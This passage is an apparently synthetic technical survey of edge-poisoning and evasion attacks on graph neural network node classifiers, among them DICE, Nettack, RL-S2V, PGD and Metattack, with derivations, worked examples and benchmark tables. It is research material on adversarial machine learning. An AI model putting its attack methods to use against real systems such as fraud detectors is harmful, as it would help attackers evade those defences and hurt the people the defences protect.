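# Edge attacks on graph neural networks: Metattack, CLGA and their reliance on labels and node features

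## Node classification on graphs and what an edge attack changes

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data made of things (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as papers and citations, or bank accounts and payments. An edge attack deliberately changes a small share of the edges to make the network classify nodes badly. Research on such attacks began in 2018, and two methods recur throughout it. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLGA (Contrastive Loss Gradient Attack). Later work on other kinds of graph has set both aside, arguing that they rely heavily on node labels and node features. Whether that is right depends on where labels and features enter the attacker's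 calculation.

Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls graph neural networks the default class of model for data with relational structure and includes fraud detection among the uses surveyed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* that a fraudster can evade such a detector by faking connections with several high-credit customers. On a social network, an attacker only has to open some accounts and follow people to add connections.

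### The task

A graph consists of N nodes and the edges that join some pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix A is an N × N table with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. If the edges have no direction, an edge between nodes i and j appears twice, at entries (i, j) and (j, i). Many graphs also have a vector of features for each node, and these vectors form the rows of the feature matrix X. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A paper's features record which words it contains, and its label is its subject area.

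Node classification means predicting the missing labels of nodes in a graph. In the usual semi-supervised version, the model has labels for a few nodes and must infer the rest. This version is also transductive, which means that the unlabelled nodes are present during training, with their edges and features. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, still define the task this way, and they stress how few labels the common graph datasets have compared with image datasets. Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes and hid the other labels from both the attacker and the classifier. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a smaller share, training on 20 labelled papers per class, which is about 5% of one citation graph and under 4% of another.

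### How a graph convolutional network uses the edges

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the one that most edge attacks aim at. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one vector per node, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that the network learns, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero. Adding the identity matrix I joins every node to itself, so that its own features take part in the average. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of neighbours plus one. The normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ therefore gives the link between nodes i and j a weight of $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$, where $\tilde{d}_i$ is node i's entry in $\tilde{D}$.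 The standard classifier has two such layers and ends in a softmax, which turns each node's scores into probabilities for the classes:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\text{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy summed over the labelled nodes only. Cross-entropy is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct class.

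A small case shows what one edge can do. Take a paper v on neural networks that shares citation links with two others, a and b, which are also linked to each other. Suppose that the learned weights boil each paper's words down to a single score, positive for neural networks and negative for databases, and that v, a and b each score 1. All three have two neighbours, so $\tilde{d} = 3$ for each, and every weight in v's average is 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3. The layer's output for v is

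1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1,

and the model correctly files v under neural networks.

Now an attacker adds an edge between v and w, a database paper with a score of −4 and one earlier citation link. This raises $\tilde{d}$ to 4 for v and to 3 for w. The weight of v on itself falls to 1/4, and the weights on a, b and w are each 1/√(4 × 3) ≈ 0.289. The output becomes

0.25 × 1 + 0.289 × 1 + 0.289 × 1 + 0.289 × (−4) ≈ −0.33,

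and v turns into a database paper, although not a word in it has changed. If w had been a neural-network paper with a score of +4, the same edge would have pushed the output up to about 1.98 and made the correct answer safer.

The effect of the new edge also depends on how many neighbours v has. If v has 27 neighbours instead of two, and each scores 1 and has 27 neighbours of its own, the same edge to w lowers v's output only from 1 to about 0.55. A second layer repeats the averaging, so w's words also reach a and b, even though the new edge isn't attached to either. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node without altering its features or any edge attached to it.

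The averaging that makes the model fragile also improves its accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), one of several papers to have measured the gain, reports an accuracy of 0.798 for a two-layer GCN, against 0.559 for a two-layer network that ignores the edges.

### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps because, in many graphs, neighbours tend to belong to the same class, a tendency called homophily. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, measure it as the fraction of edges whose two ends share a label. This fraction is 0.804 for the citation graph Cora and 0.736 for CiteSeer. If Cora's seven classes were equal in size, placing edges at random would give about 0.14.

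Zhu and colleagues also proved that the direction of the hand calculation holds more generally in a simplified setting, with a two-layer network without nonlinear steps, nodes of equal degree, and features that are a noisy copy of the label. If such a graph is homophilous, changing one edge can hurt a node's prediction only if it lowers homophily, either by adding an edge between classes or by removing one within a class. Many changes that lower homophily do no damage, however. Changing an edge attached to the node itself does more harm than changing one further away.

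Their experiments on real graphs are consistent with this. They used Nettack, a 2018 attack on single nodes, to change one edge per target. Of the 150 successful changes on Cora, all but one added an edge, and all lowered homophily. On a patent graph with a homophily of only 0.134, about 65% of the successful changes joined nodes whose true classes differed, but all of them joined nodes to which a GCN had assigned different classes. A model's predicted classes can therefore be a better guide to harmful edges than the true classes, which affects how much an attacker loses by not having the true labels.

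### Kinds of attack

A flip adds one missing edge or removes one existing edge. The budget is the largest number of flips the attacker may make, and 5% of the number of edges is a common choice. Moving one end of an edge to another node takes two flips, a removal and an addition. Zügner and Günnemann also require that no node lose its last edge and that the distribution of the number of neighbours shift only slightly. These limits are meant to keep the attack unnoticed, but *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) observes that what counts as unnoticeable is far less clear in a graph than in an image.

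A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from bad data. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model uses it to make predictions. Zhang and colleagues consider evasion awkward for node classification because the model has already seen every node during training, but Zhu and colleagues tested both types. Attacks can also be targeted, which means they try to get chosen nodes misclassified, or untargeted, which means they try to lower accuracy over all nodes. Metattack and CLGA are both untargeted poisoning attacks.

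The victim is the model the attacker wants to damage. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim can train a surrogate model, choose flips that harm it, and hope that they also harm the victim. The review by Jin and colleagues defines the following terms for how much an attacker knows.

| Setting | Graph and features | Training labels | Victim's trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes |
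| Gray-box | yes | yes | no |
| Black-box | yes | no | no, but the attacker may query the victim for outputs |

In this scheme, training labels are what separate gray-box from black-box attacks, so the review's description of Metattack as gray-box implies that it uses labels. CLGA uses the graph and the features but no labels, which puts it closer to the black-box row, although it does not query the victim model. Usage varies, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) classifies gradient attacks that work through a surrogate as "transfer-based black-box", whether or not they use labels. Checking what an attack takes as input is therefore safer than relying on what it is called.

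An attacker can lower a GCN's accuracy substantially by changing a small share of the edges. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports results for GCNs trained on versions of Cora that Metattack had altered. Accuracy fell from 83.5% on the clean graph to 76.6% with 5% of the edges changed, and to 47.5% with 25% changed. A model that used only the node features reached 62.1%, so with 25% of the edges changed, using the graph was worse than ignoring it.

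### The attack as a two-level problem

Poisoning is harder to plan than evasion because each flip also changes what the model will learn. Write A′ for the changed adjacency matrix, f for the model, θ for its weights, $y_L$ for the labels of the labelled nodes and Δ for the budget. An untargeted poisoning attack then looks for

$$\max_{A'} \; L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y_{\text{attack}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X),\, y_L\big), \quad \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

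The inner level, on the right, trains the model on the changed graph until its weights settle at θ\*. The outer level selects the flips that make the trained model's errors as large as possible. The last condition lets A′ and A differ in at most 2Δ entries, because each flip changes two entries of the table. If the inner level uses the original A while the outer level keeps A′, the formula describes an evasion attack.

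An attacker cannot try every set of edge flips. Cora's largest connected component has 2,485 nodes, which gives about 3.1 million node pairs that could be flipped, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows 253 flips. The number of ways to choose those flips has more than a thousand digits, and testing each set would require training a new model. Practical attacks mostly use gradients to find good flips.

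Labels enter the formula in two places, and an attacker can treat each differently. In the inner level, $y_L$ trains the surrogate. In the outer level, the attacker counts errors against $y_{\text{attack}}$. Ideally, $y_{\text{attack}}$ would be the true classes of the unlabelled nodes, but these are unknown outside experiments. The attacker can instead count errors on the labelled nodes, reasoning that a model that fails on its own training data will probably fail elsewhere, or use pseudo-labels, the classes that a model predicts for the unlabelled nodes. Metattack has a version of each kind. Pseudo-labels still depend on real labels, since the model that produces them is trained on $y_L$. To avoid labels entirely, an attacker has to replace the loss at both levels with one that doesn't use classes, as CLGA does.

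The feature matrix X also appears at both levels, inside f. In their standard forms, neither attack alters X, but a GCN cannot run without it because the first layer multiplies $\hat{A}$ by X. However, X does not have to contain information. In timing tests on random graphs, Kipf and Welling set X to the identity matrix, which gives each node a vector with a single 1 in a different position. The product $\hat{A}XW$ then reduces to $\hat{A}W$, and the network learns a separate row of weights for every node. An attack that requires a feature matrix may therefore still work when no attributes exist, though experiments are needed to show how well.

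The victim model's owner may train it with labels that the attacker never had, and researchers need true labels to measure the loss of accuracy even when the attack used none.

### The recurring datasets

Four small graphs appear in most of the experiments. Cora, Cora-ML and CiteSeer are citation graphs. PolBlogs consists of political blogs from around the 2004 US election and the links between them. The table gives counts for the largest connected part of each graph. The Cora-ML counts come from Zügner and Günnemann, and the others come from the defence paper by Jin and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from these counts.

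| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Average number of neighbours | Flips at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.1 | 253 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 2,879 | 5.7 | 399 |
| CiteSeer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.5 | 183 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | none | 27.4 | 835 |

Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, and papers can also use different versions of a graph under the same name. Zhang and colleagues tested CLGA on the full graphs, including the parts disconnected from the rest: Cora with 2,708 nodes and 5,278 edges, CiteSeer with 3,327 and 4,552, and PolBlogs with 1,490 and 16,715. Kipf and Welling list the same numbers of nodes for Cora and CiteSeer but somewhat more edges. Accuracies from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly, even when the dataset and the budget appear to match.

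PolBlogs matters most for the question of features because its nodes have none. To run a GCN on it, researchers have to make up a feature matrix X. Jin and colleagues used the identity matrix, and Zhang and colleagues gave each blog 32 random numbers. Both matrices distinguish the blogs from one another but contain no other information about them.

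## The first edge attacks, 2018 to 2019

The attacks of 2018 and 2019 differ mainly in how they estimate the damage from flipping an edge, and this determines what the attacker has to know. The simplest, DICE, does not estimate it at all.

### Random flips guided by classes

DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", predates research on attacking graph neural networks. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* for people who want to hide their group from community-detection software, which looks for sets of nodes with many links inside the set and few links out of it. The group can make a limited number of changes, and its members use some to cut links among themselves and the rest to add links to outsiders. They need to know who belongs to the group, but not the structure of the rest of the network. *Community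 Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses DICE as a baseline for hiding communities.

In work on node classification, DICE uses classes in place of the group. Each flip either removes a random edge between two nodes of the same class or adds a random edge between two nodes of different classes, which lowers homophily. DICE needs the nodes' classes, but no features or surrogate model. Zügner and Günnemann gave it the true classes of all nodes, including those hidden from the classifier. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) instead used a model's predicted classes for the unlabelled nodes.

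DICE does little damage. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that with a budget of 5% of Cora's edges, DICE raised a GCN's error rate on test papers only from 18.2% to 18.9%. A strong attack has to find the particular edges that affect the GCN's predictions, because lowering homophily at random is not enough.

### Scoring every flip: Nettack

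Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, which tries to get one chosen node misclassified. It can change edges, features or both. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step between the layers. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the model becomes

$$Z = \text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W).$$

The attacker trains W once, on the clean graph and its labelled nodes, and then keeps it fixed. The softmax does not affect which class comes first, so Nettack leaves it out and works directly with the scores $S = \hat{A}^2 X W$, a table with one row per node and one column per class. For a target node $v_0$ of class $c_{\text{old}}$, it tries to raise

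$$\text{margin} = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} S_{v_0,\,c} \;-\; S_{v_0,\,c_{\text{old}}}.$$

The margin is the surrogate's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the old class, which is either the node's true class or the class a model predicts for it. When the margin is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the node. At each step, Nettack calculates the margin that would result from each permitted edge flip or feature change, then makes the change that gives the highest margin. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

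Nettack can score so many flips quickly because its surrogate is simple. The product XW stays the same when only edges change, and the target's scores depend on one row of $\hat{A}^2$. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of this row in constant time after a flip. Nettack therefore computes the exact effect of each flip on the surrogate, although the effect on the victim may differ.

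The attacker may control only some of the nodes, and every change must involve one of them. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, such as some of the target's neighbours.

Nettack uses two tests to keep its changes plausible. The first checks the degree distribution, which is the number of nodes with each number of neighbours. In many real networks this roughly follows a power law, with the number of nodes of degree x proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Nettack runs a likelihood-ratio test of whether the same power law fits the graph before and after the change, and it rejects any flip that brings the test statistic to 0.004 or above. This threshold is so strict that two samples drawn from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

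The second test applies to features the attacker adds. Nettack may add a word to a paper only if the word appears often enough with the paper's existing words elsewhere in the graph. In attacks on neural-network papers, the words it changed most often included "david" and "accomplished" without this rule, and "bayesian" and "inference" with it.

For their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues used five random splits of the data and chose 40 target nodes in each that the surrogate had classified correctly on the clean graph. The budget for each target was its number of neighbours plus two. They then retrained a GCN on each changed graph. The table gives the share of targets that this GCN still classified correctly. The random attack adds edges from the target to nodes of other classes, and the influencer attack alters five of the target's neighbours rather than the target itself.

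| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The flips also harmed models other than the one Nettack used to choose them. DeepWalk, which learns from edges alone, fell from 82% correct to 2% on Cora-ML. Nodes with many neighbours were slightly harder to attack, but even among targets with more than 100 neighbours, only 5% were still classified correctly. Nettack still performed strongly in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which gives it average ranks between 1.40 and 1.67 in three sets of tests.

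Nettack uses labels to train W and features to compute the scores. It can also change features, but this is optional. On the surrogate, changing edges raised the margin more than changing features did, and changing both worked best.

### Learning from the victim's answers: RL-S2V

A surrogate like Nettack's requires training labels, and Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot always get them. An attacker who can query the victim model can instead use RL-S2V, which Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) developed in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, and S2V stands for structure2vec, the graph neural network that the attack uses to represent the graph.

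RL-S2V models an attack as a short game in which each move is one flip and the state is the partly changed graph together with the target node. After the last flip, the victim classifies the target, and the attacker receives its only reward, which is +1 if the prediction differs from the target's label and −1 otherwise. Over many such games, the attacker learns a function Q that estimates the final reward of each possible move, and it then plays the move with the highest estimate.

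Comparing all pairs of nodes at every move would take too long, so RL-S2V splits each move in two, choosing one end of the edge and then the other. On the full Cora graph of 2,708 nodes, it compares about 5,400 options per move instead of nearly 3.7 million. The attack also learns a single Q for all targets, so it can attack nodes it has never queried the victim about.

In the node classification experiments, the attack could delete only one edge, within two steps of the target. The victim was an already trained GCN, so this was an evasion attack. On Cora, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%. Deleting a random edge lowered it to 78.5%, and trying every permitted deletion lowered it to 70.7%, so the learned policy came close to the best possible result. On a second set of nodes, for which the attack could not query the victim, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, while exhaustive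 search lowered it to 70.8%. On a graph of financial transactions with 2.4 million nodes, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 85.4%.

Dai and colleagues compared RL-S2V with GradArgmax, a white-box attack that uses the victim model's gradients. GradArgmax lowered accuracy on Cora to 71.3%, so full access to the model gave no advantage over RL-S2V when the attacker could delete only one edge. The result might differ if the attacker could change more edges.

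RL-S2V does not use training labels, but its reward depends on the target's label. The attacker could probably replace that label with the victim's prediction on the clean graph, since the aim is to change that prediction. The Q function also takes node features as input.

### Ranking flips by gradient

Gradients offer a faster way to compare flips. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, train an ordinary GCN on the clean graph and compute the cross-entropy $L_t$ for the target node alone. They then treat the adjacency matrix as if its entries could vary continuously, and calculate

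$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

for every pair of nodes. A positive value means that adding the edge should increase the loss, and a negative value means that removing it should. Because an undirected edge appears twice in the matrix, the attack averages $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$. It flips the pair with the largest absolute value, skipping pairs where the suggested change is impossible, such as adding an edge that already exists. It then recomputes the gradients and chooses the next flip.

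Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20 flips per target and retrained the GCN on the changed graph. On Cora, the fast gradient attack succeeded on every target. It needed 2.5 flips on average when it could change any edge, and 3.2 when it could change only the target's own edges. Nettack succeeded on 93% of targets with an average of 6.1 flips, and a version of DICE centred on the target succeeded on 55%. The denser PolBlogs graph was harder to attack. The fast gradient attack succeeded on 88% of its targets, with an average of 8.4 flips.

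Zügner and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion about gradients. In their tests, a gradient attack left 41% of the PolBlogs targets correctly classified, compared with 6% for Nettack. Neither result settles which method is better, because the two comparisons used different targets and budgets. Chen and colleagues also ran Nettack with edge changes only and kept its restriction on the degree distribution, a restriction their own attack did not have.

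There is a real problem with gradients, however. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a flip changes an entry by a full 1. Take again the neural-network paper v, whose output fell from 1 to −0.33 when it gained an edge to the database paper w. If the new edge could have any strength a between 0 and 1, v's output would be

$$\frac{1}{3+a} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{3(3+a)}} - \frac{4a}{\sqrt{(3+a)(2+a)}}.$$

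The slope of this curve at a = 0 is about −1.86, so the gradient predicts a fall of 1.86, but the actual fall is 1.33. The gradient can also have the wrong sign. If w had a score of +0.57 instead of −4, the slope would be about +0.01, but adding the full edge would lower the output by about 0.01. Zügner and colleagues found errors in both size and sign when they compared gradients with actual changes in loss.

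### Relaxing the flips: PGD and min-max

Xu and colleagues dealt with this problem by letting edges change gradually during the search and turning the result into whole flips only at the end. Their attacks are untargeted. Each pair of nodes has a variable s, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise. The first attack, PGD (projected gradient descent), allows every s to take any value between 0 and 1, as long as they add up to no more than the budget ε. It then repeats two steps, 200 times in their experiments:

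$$a = s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f\big(s^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad s^{(t)} = \Pi(a).$$

The first step, with step size $\eta_t$, moves all the variables at once in the direction that most reduces f, which is low when the GCN makes many errors. The second step, the projection Π, returns the variables to the permitted range by setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the total would still exceed the budget, the projection first subtracts the same number μ from every entry of a. It uses bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains μ, to find the value that makes the total equal the budget. For example, if three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the budget is 1.5, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and returns 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2.

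PGD draws 20 random sets of flips, including each pair with probability equal to its final value s, and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget.

The authors tried two versions of f. One is the negative cross-entropy. The other, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, is

$$f_i = \max\Big\{ Z_{i,y_i} - \max_{c \neq y_i} Z_{i,c},\; -\kappa \Big\},$$

where $Z_{i,c}$ is the probability that the GCN gives to class c for node i, and $y_i$ is the node's class. Once a node is wrong by a margin of κ, pushing it further brings no benefit, so the attack can spend its budget on other nodes.

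PGD assumes that the GCN's weights stay fixed. A victim that trains on the changed graph may adapt to the flips, and the second attack, min-max, is meant to account for this. It alternates between updating the GCN's weights to reduce its errors on the current graph and updating s to increase those errors. In the experiments, each update of s followed 20 training steps.

The table below shows the share of test nodes that a GCN with fixed weights misclassified when Xu and colleagues attacked it with a budget of 5% of the edges. For attacks with two versions, it gives the result for the one with the cross-entropy loss. The greedy attack also uses gradients but makes only one flip at a time.

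| Attack on a fixed GCN | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy gradient | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Min-max | 26.4% | 34.1% |
| PGD | 28.0% | 36.0% |

PGD beat the greedy attack on both graphs, which suggests that optimising all flips together helps. Min-max did worse than PGD here because it is designed for a model that can adapt. It raised the error on Cora to 30.8%, roughly level with Metattack, when the GCN's weights came from the min-max procedure itself. The authors warn that this comparison is not quite fair, since those weights may perform poorly even without an attack.

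Both attacks sum f over all nodes, so they need a class for each one. For the test nodes, Xu and colleagues used pseudo-labels from a separate model trained on 140 labelled papers in Cora and 120 in CiteSeer. The GCN under attack also takes the papers' words as input. Later attacks with a fixed budget often use the same relaxation, according to *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024).

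### Attacking embeddings without labels or features

All the methods so far measure damage by misclassification, so they need some source of class labels. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, measured damage differently and attacked DeepWalk, which gives each node an embedding, a short vector that describes its position in the graph. DeepWalk takes random walks along the edges and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on a walk. It uses neither labels nor features, though its user can later train a classifier on the vectors.

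Random walks are an obstacle for the attacker, because one cannot take a gradient through random sampling. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided the walks by building on a proof that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to compressing a matrix calculated directly from the edges. That matrix is log(max(M, 1)), with

$$M = \frac{\text{vol}(A)}{T b} \Big( \sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r \Big) D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1} A.$$

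Here D is the diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees, vol(A) is the sum of all entries of A, and b is a DeepWalk training parameter. Entry (i, j) of $P^r$ is the probability that a walk from node i is at node j after r steps, and T is the largest number of steps over which DeepWalk counts two nodes as close.

An embedding with K dimensions can reproduce only the part of the matrix that belongs to its K largest singular values, which measure the strength of the matrix's main patterns. The loss of the best possible embedding is what remains:

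$$\mathcal{L} = \Big( \sum_{p > K} \sigma_p^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

This turns the two-level problem into a problem with one level, since the attacker can calculate the loss after training without training anything.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would still be too slow, so the attack estimates how they change. It first solves $Au = \lambda Du$ for the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u of the clean graph. Flipping the pair (i, j) then changes each eigenvalue by approximately

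$$\Delta\lambda = (1 - 2A_{ij})\big(2u_i u_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big).$$

The first factor is +1 for an added edge and −1 for a removed one. If λ is 0.5 and the two nodes have entries of 0.1 and −0.1 in the eigenvector, adding an edge between them lowers the eigenvalue by about 0.03. If both entries are 0.1, the new edge raises it by about 0.01. The attack uses the new eigenvalues to calculate upper bounds on the singular values of M and then estimates the loss from those bounds, for which it has to ignore the logarithm. It scores every edge it may remove and a random sample of 20,000 edges it could add, then chooses the flips with the highest estimated loss.

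Despite these shortcuts, the estimate had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss across 20,000 possible flips on Cora-ML. A gradient-based estimate reached only 0.11, which again suggests that gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of flipping a whole edge.

On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the embeddings by more than 23%. The flips also transferred to GCNs, but less reliably. Removing 500 edges from CiteSeer, 13.6% of the total, lowered a GCN's F1 score (a measure of classification quality) by 8.6%. On Cora-ML, the attack lowered it by 3.3% with 250 edges removed and 2.3% with 500. Removing the most central edges instead lowered it by 6.3% and 0.6%. The attack therefore has some effect on GCNs, but these results are not evidence that it matches attacks designed for them.

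The same paper contains a targeted version that uses labels, because it aims to change a particular node's classification rather than damage the embeddings in general. It trains a classifier on the clean embeddings and chooses the flips that most reduce the margin of the target's true class. With a budget of the target's degree plus three, 78% of nodes on Cora-ML were misclassified, compared with 34% for random flips. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) also attacks DeepWalk, along with a similar method called LINE, to spoil the prediction of missing links. From the start, whether an attack used labels depended on how the attacker chose to measure damage.

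### The families compared

In the table, N is the number of nodes, E the number of edges, Δ the budget, F the number of features per node, h the size of the target's two-step neighbourhood, m the number of nodes the attacker controls, and C the number of possible additions that the DeepWalk attack samples. The table shows how running time grows with these numbers. The timing column describes the main experiments, and the DICE row covers its use in node classification.

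| Attack | Goal | Timing | Use of labels | Use of features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Lower overall accuracy, or misclassify one node | Mostly poisoning | True or predicted classes decide which flips are allowed | None | One random draw per flip |
| Nettack | Misclassify one node | Evasion and poisoning | Training labels for the surrogate, and the target's true or predicted class | Input to the surrogate; may also change them | Δ · m · (N · h + F) |
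| RL-S2V | Misclassify one node | Evasion | The target's label, for the reward; no training labels | Input to the Q function | N + E per attack, after learning Q |
| Fast gradient attack | Misclassify one node | Poisoning, with gradients from a GCN trained on the clean graph | Training labels and the target's class | Input to the GCN | Gradients for about N² pairs per flip |
| PGD | Lower overall accuracy | Evasion | Training labels, plus pseudo-labels for test nodes | Input to the GCN | About N²/2 variables per step |
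| Min-max | Lower overall accuracy | Retrains the model during the attack | As for PGD | Input to the GCN | As for PGD, plus training steps |
| DeepWalk attack, general version | Damage all embeddings | Poisoning | None | None | N · E + C · N log N |

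## Metattack, 2019: gradients taken through training

The gradient attacks in the previous section, including min-max, treat the model's weights as constants when they calculate the effect of changing an edge. Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack without this simplification, because a poisoning attacker needs to estimate how badly a model will do after training on the changed graph.

The technique comes from meta-learning, which tries to improve the learning process itself. Researchers in that field tune hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that stay fixed during training) by calculating how the loss at the end of training depends on them. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and uses the same calculation to increase the loss. Others had already poisoned simple linear classifiers this way, but had little success against deep networks. According to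 Zügner and Günnemann, Metattack was the first poisoning attack to lower a node classifier's accuracy over the whole graph.

### The meta-gradient

Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and takes T steps of gradient descent with learning rate α:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big).$$

The graph A appears in every step, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on it. Changing an entry of A therefore affects the loss L after training in two ways:

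$$\frac{dL}{dA} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}}_{\text{weights held fixed}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA}}_{\text{through training}}.$$

The term on the left is the ordinary gradient that earlier attacks used. The term on the right measures how the change to the graph would have altered the trained weights, and what those altered weights would do to the loss. Their sum is the meta-gradient. To find $d\theta_T/dA$, the attacker follows the change through each training step:

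$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha \frac{d}{dA} \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big), \qquad \frac{d\theta_0}{dA} = 0.$$

The starting value is zero because the random initial weights do not depend on the graph. The last term is the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. Automatic differentiation software records all T steps and works backwards through them.

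Metattack has two main versions, which differ in the loss L they try to raise. Meta-Train uses the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes. Meta-Self uses the cross-entropy on the unlabelled nodes, with pseudo-labels in place of their true classes. Zügner and Günnemann note that a model can fit its training nodes closely and still do badly elsewhere, so the training loss does not always reflect damage to the unlabelled nodes.

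### A worked example

A model with a single weight w shows what the extra term adds. A labelled node has feature 1 and target 1. The attacker can connect it to a node with feature −1 by an edge of strength a, from 0 to 1. The model adds up the features of a node and its neighbours, without normalising, and multiplies the sum by w. The labelled node's sum is then 1 − a, and its prediction is w(1 − a).

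Training tries to reduce half the squared error, ½(w(1 − a) − 1)². It starts at w = 0, where the slope with respect to w is −(1 − a), and takes one step of size 0.5. The trained weight is

w = 0.5(1 − a).

A separate test node also has feature 1 and target 1, and no edge to either of the others. The model's prediction for it is simply w, so its loss is

½(1 − 0.5(1 − a))² = 0.125(1 + a)².

The derivative of this loss is 0.25(1 + a), which is 0.25 at a = 0. It is nonzero only because the trained weight depends on a. If the attacker held the weight fixed at its trained value of 0.5, the test node's prediction would not depend on a, so the gradient would be zero and would give the attacker no reason to add the edge. Yet adding it raises the test node's loss from 0.125 to 0.5, because the labelled node's input becomes 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

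The meta-gradient is still a slope, so it can be as inaccurate as earlier gradients. Here it predicts a rise of 0.25, but the actual rise is 0.375.

Meta-Train would instead use the labelled node's own loss, whose meta-gradient is 0.5 at a = 0. Half of that gradient comes directly from the new edge changing the node's input, and the other half comes through training.

### The algorithm line by line

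The table lists the steps of Metattack and marks where each one uses labels and the feature matrix X.

| Step | Labels | X |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train the surrogate, softmax(Â²XW), on the original graph | Known labels | Yes |
| 2. Predict pseudo-labels for the unlabelled nodes | Only through step 1 | Yes |
| 3. Draw new random weights | None | No |
| 4. Train the surrogate for T steps on the current graph | Known labels | Yes |
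| 5. Differentiate the attack loss through those T steps | Known labels in the training steps; pseudo-labels (Meta-Self) or known labels (Meta-Train) in the loss | Yes |
| 6. Multiply the meta-gradient of each pair of nodes by 1 − 2a | None | No |
| 7. Find the allowed pair with the highest score | None | No |
| 8. Flip that pair and return to step 3, until the budget runs out | None | No |

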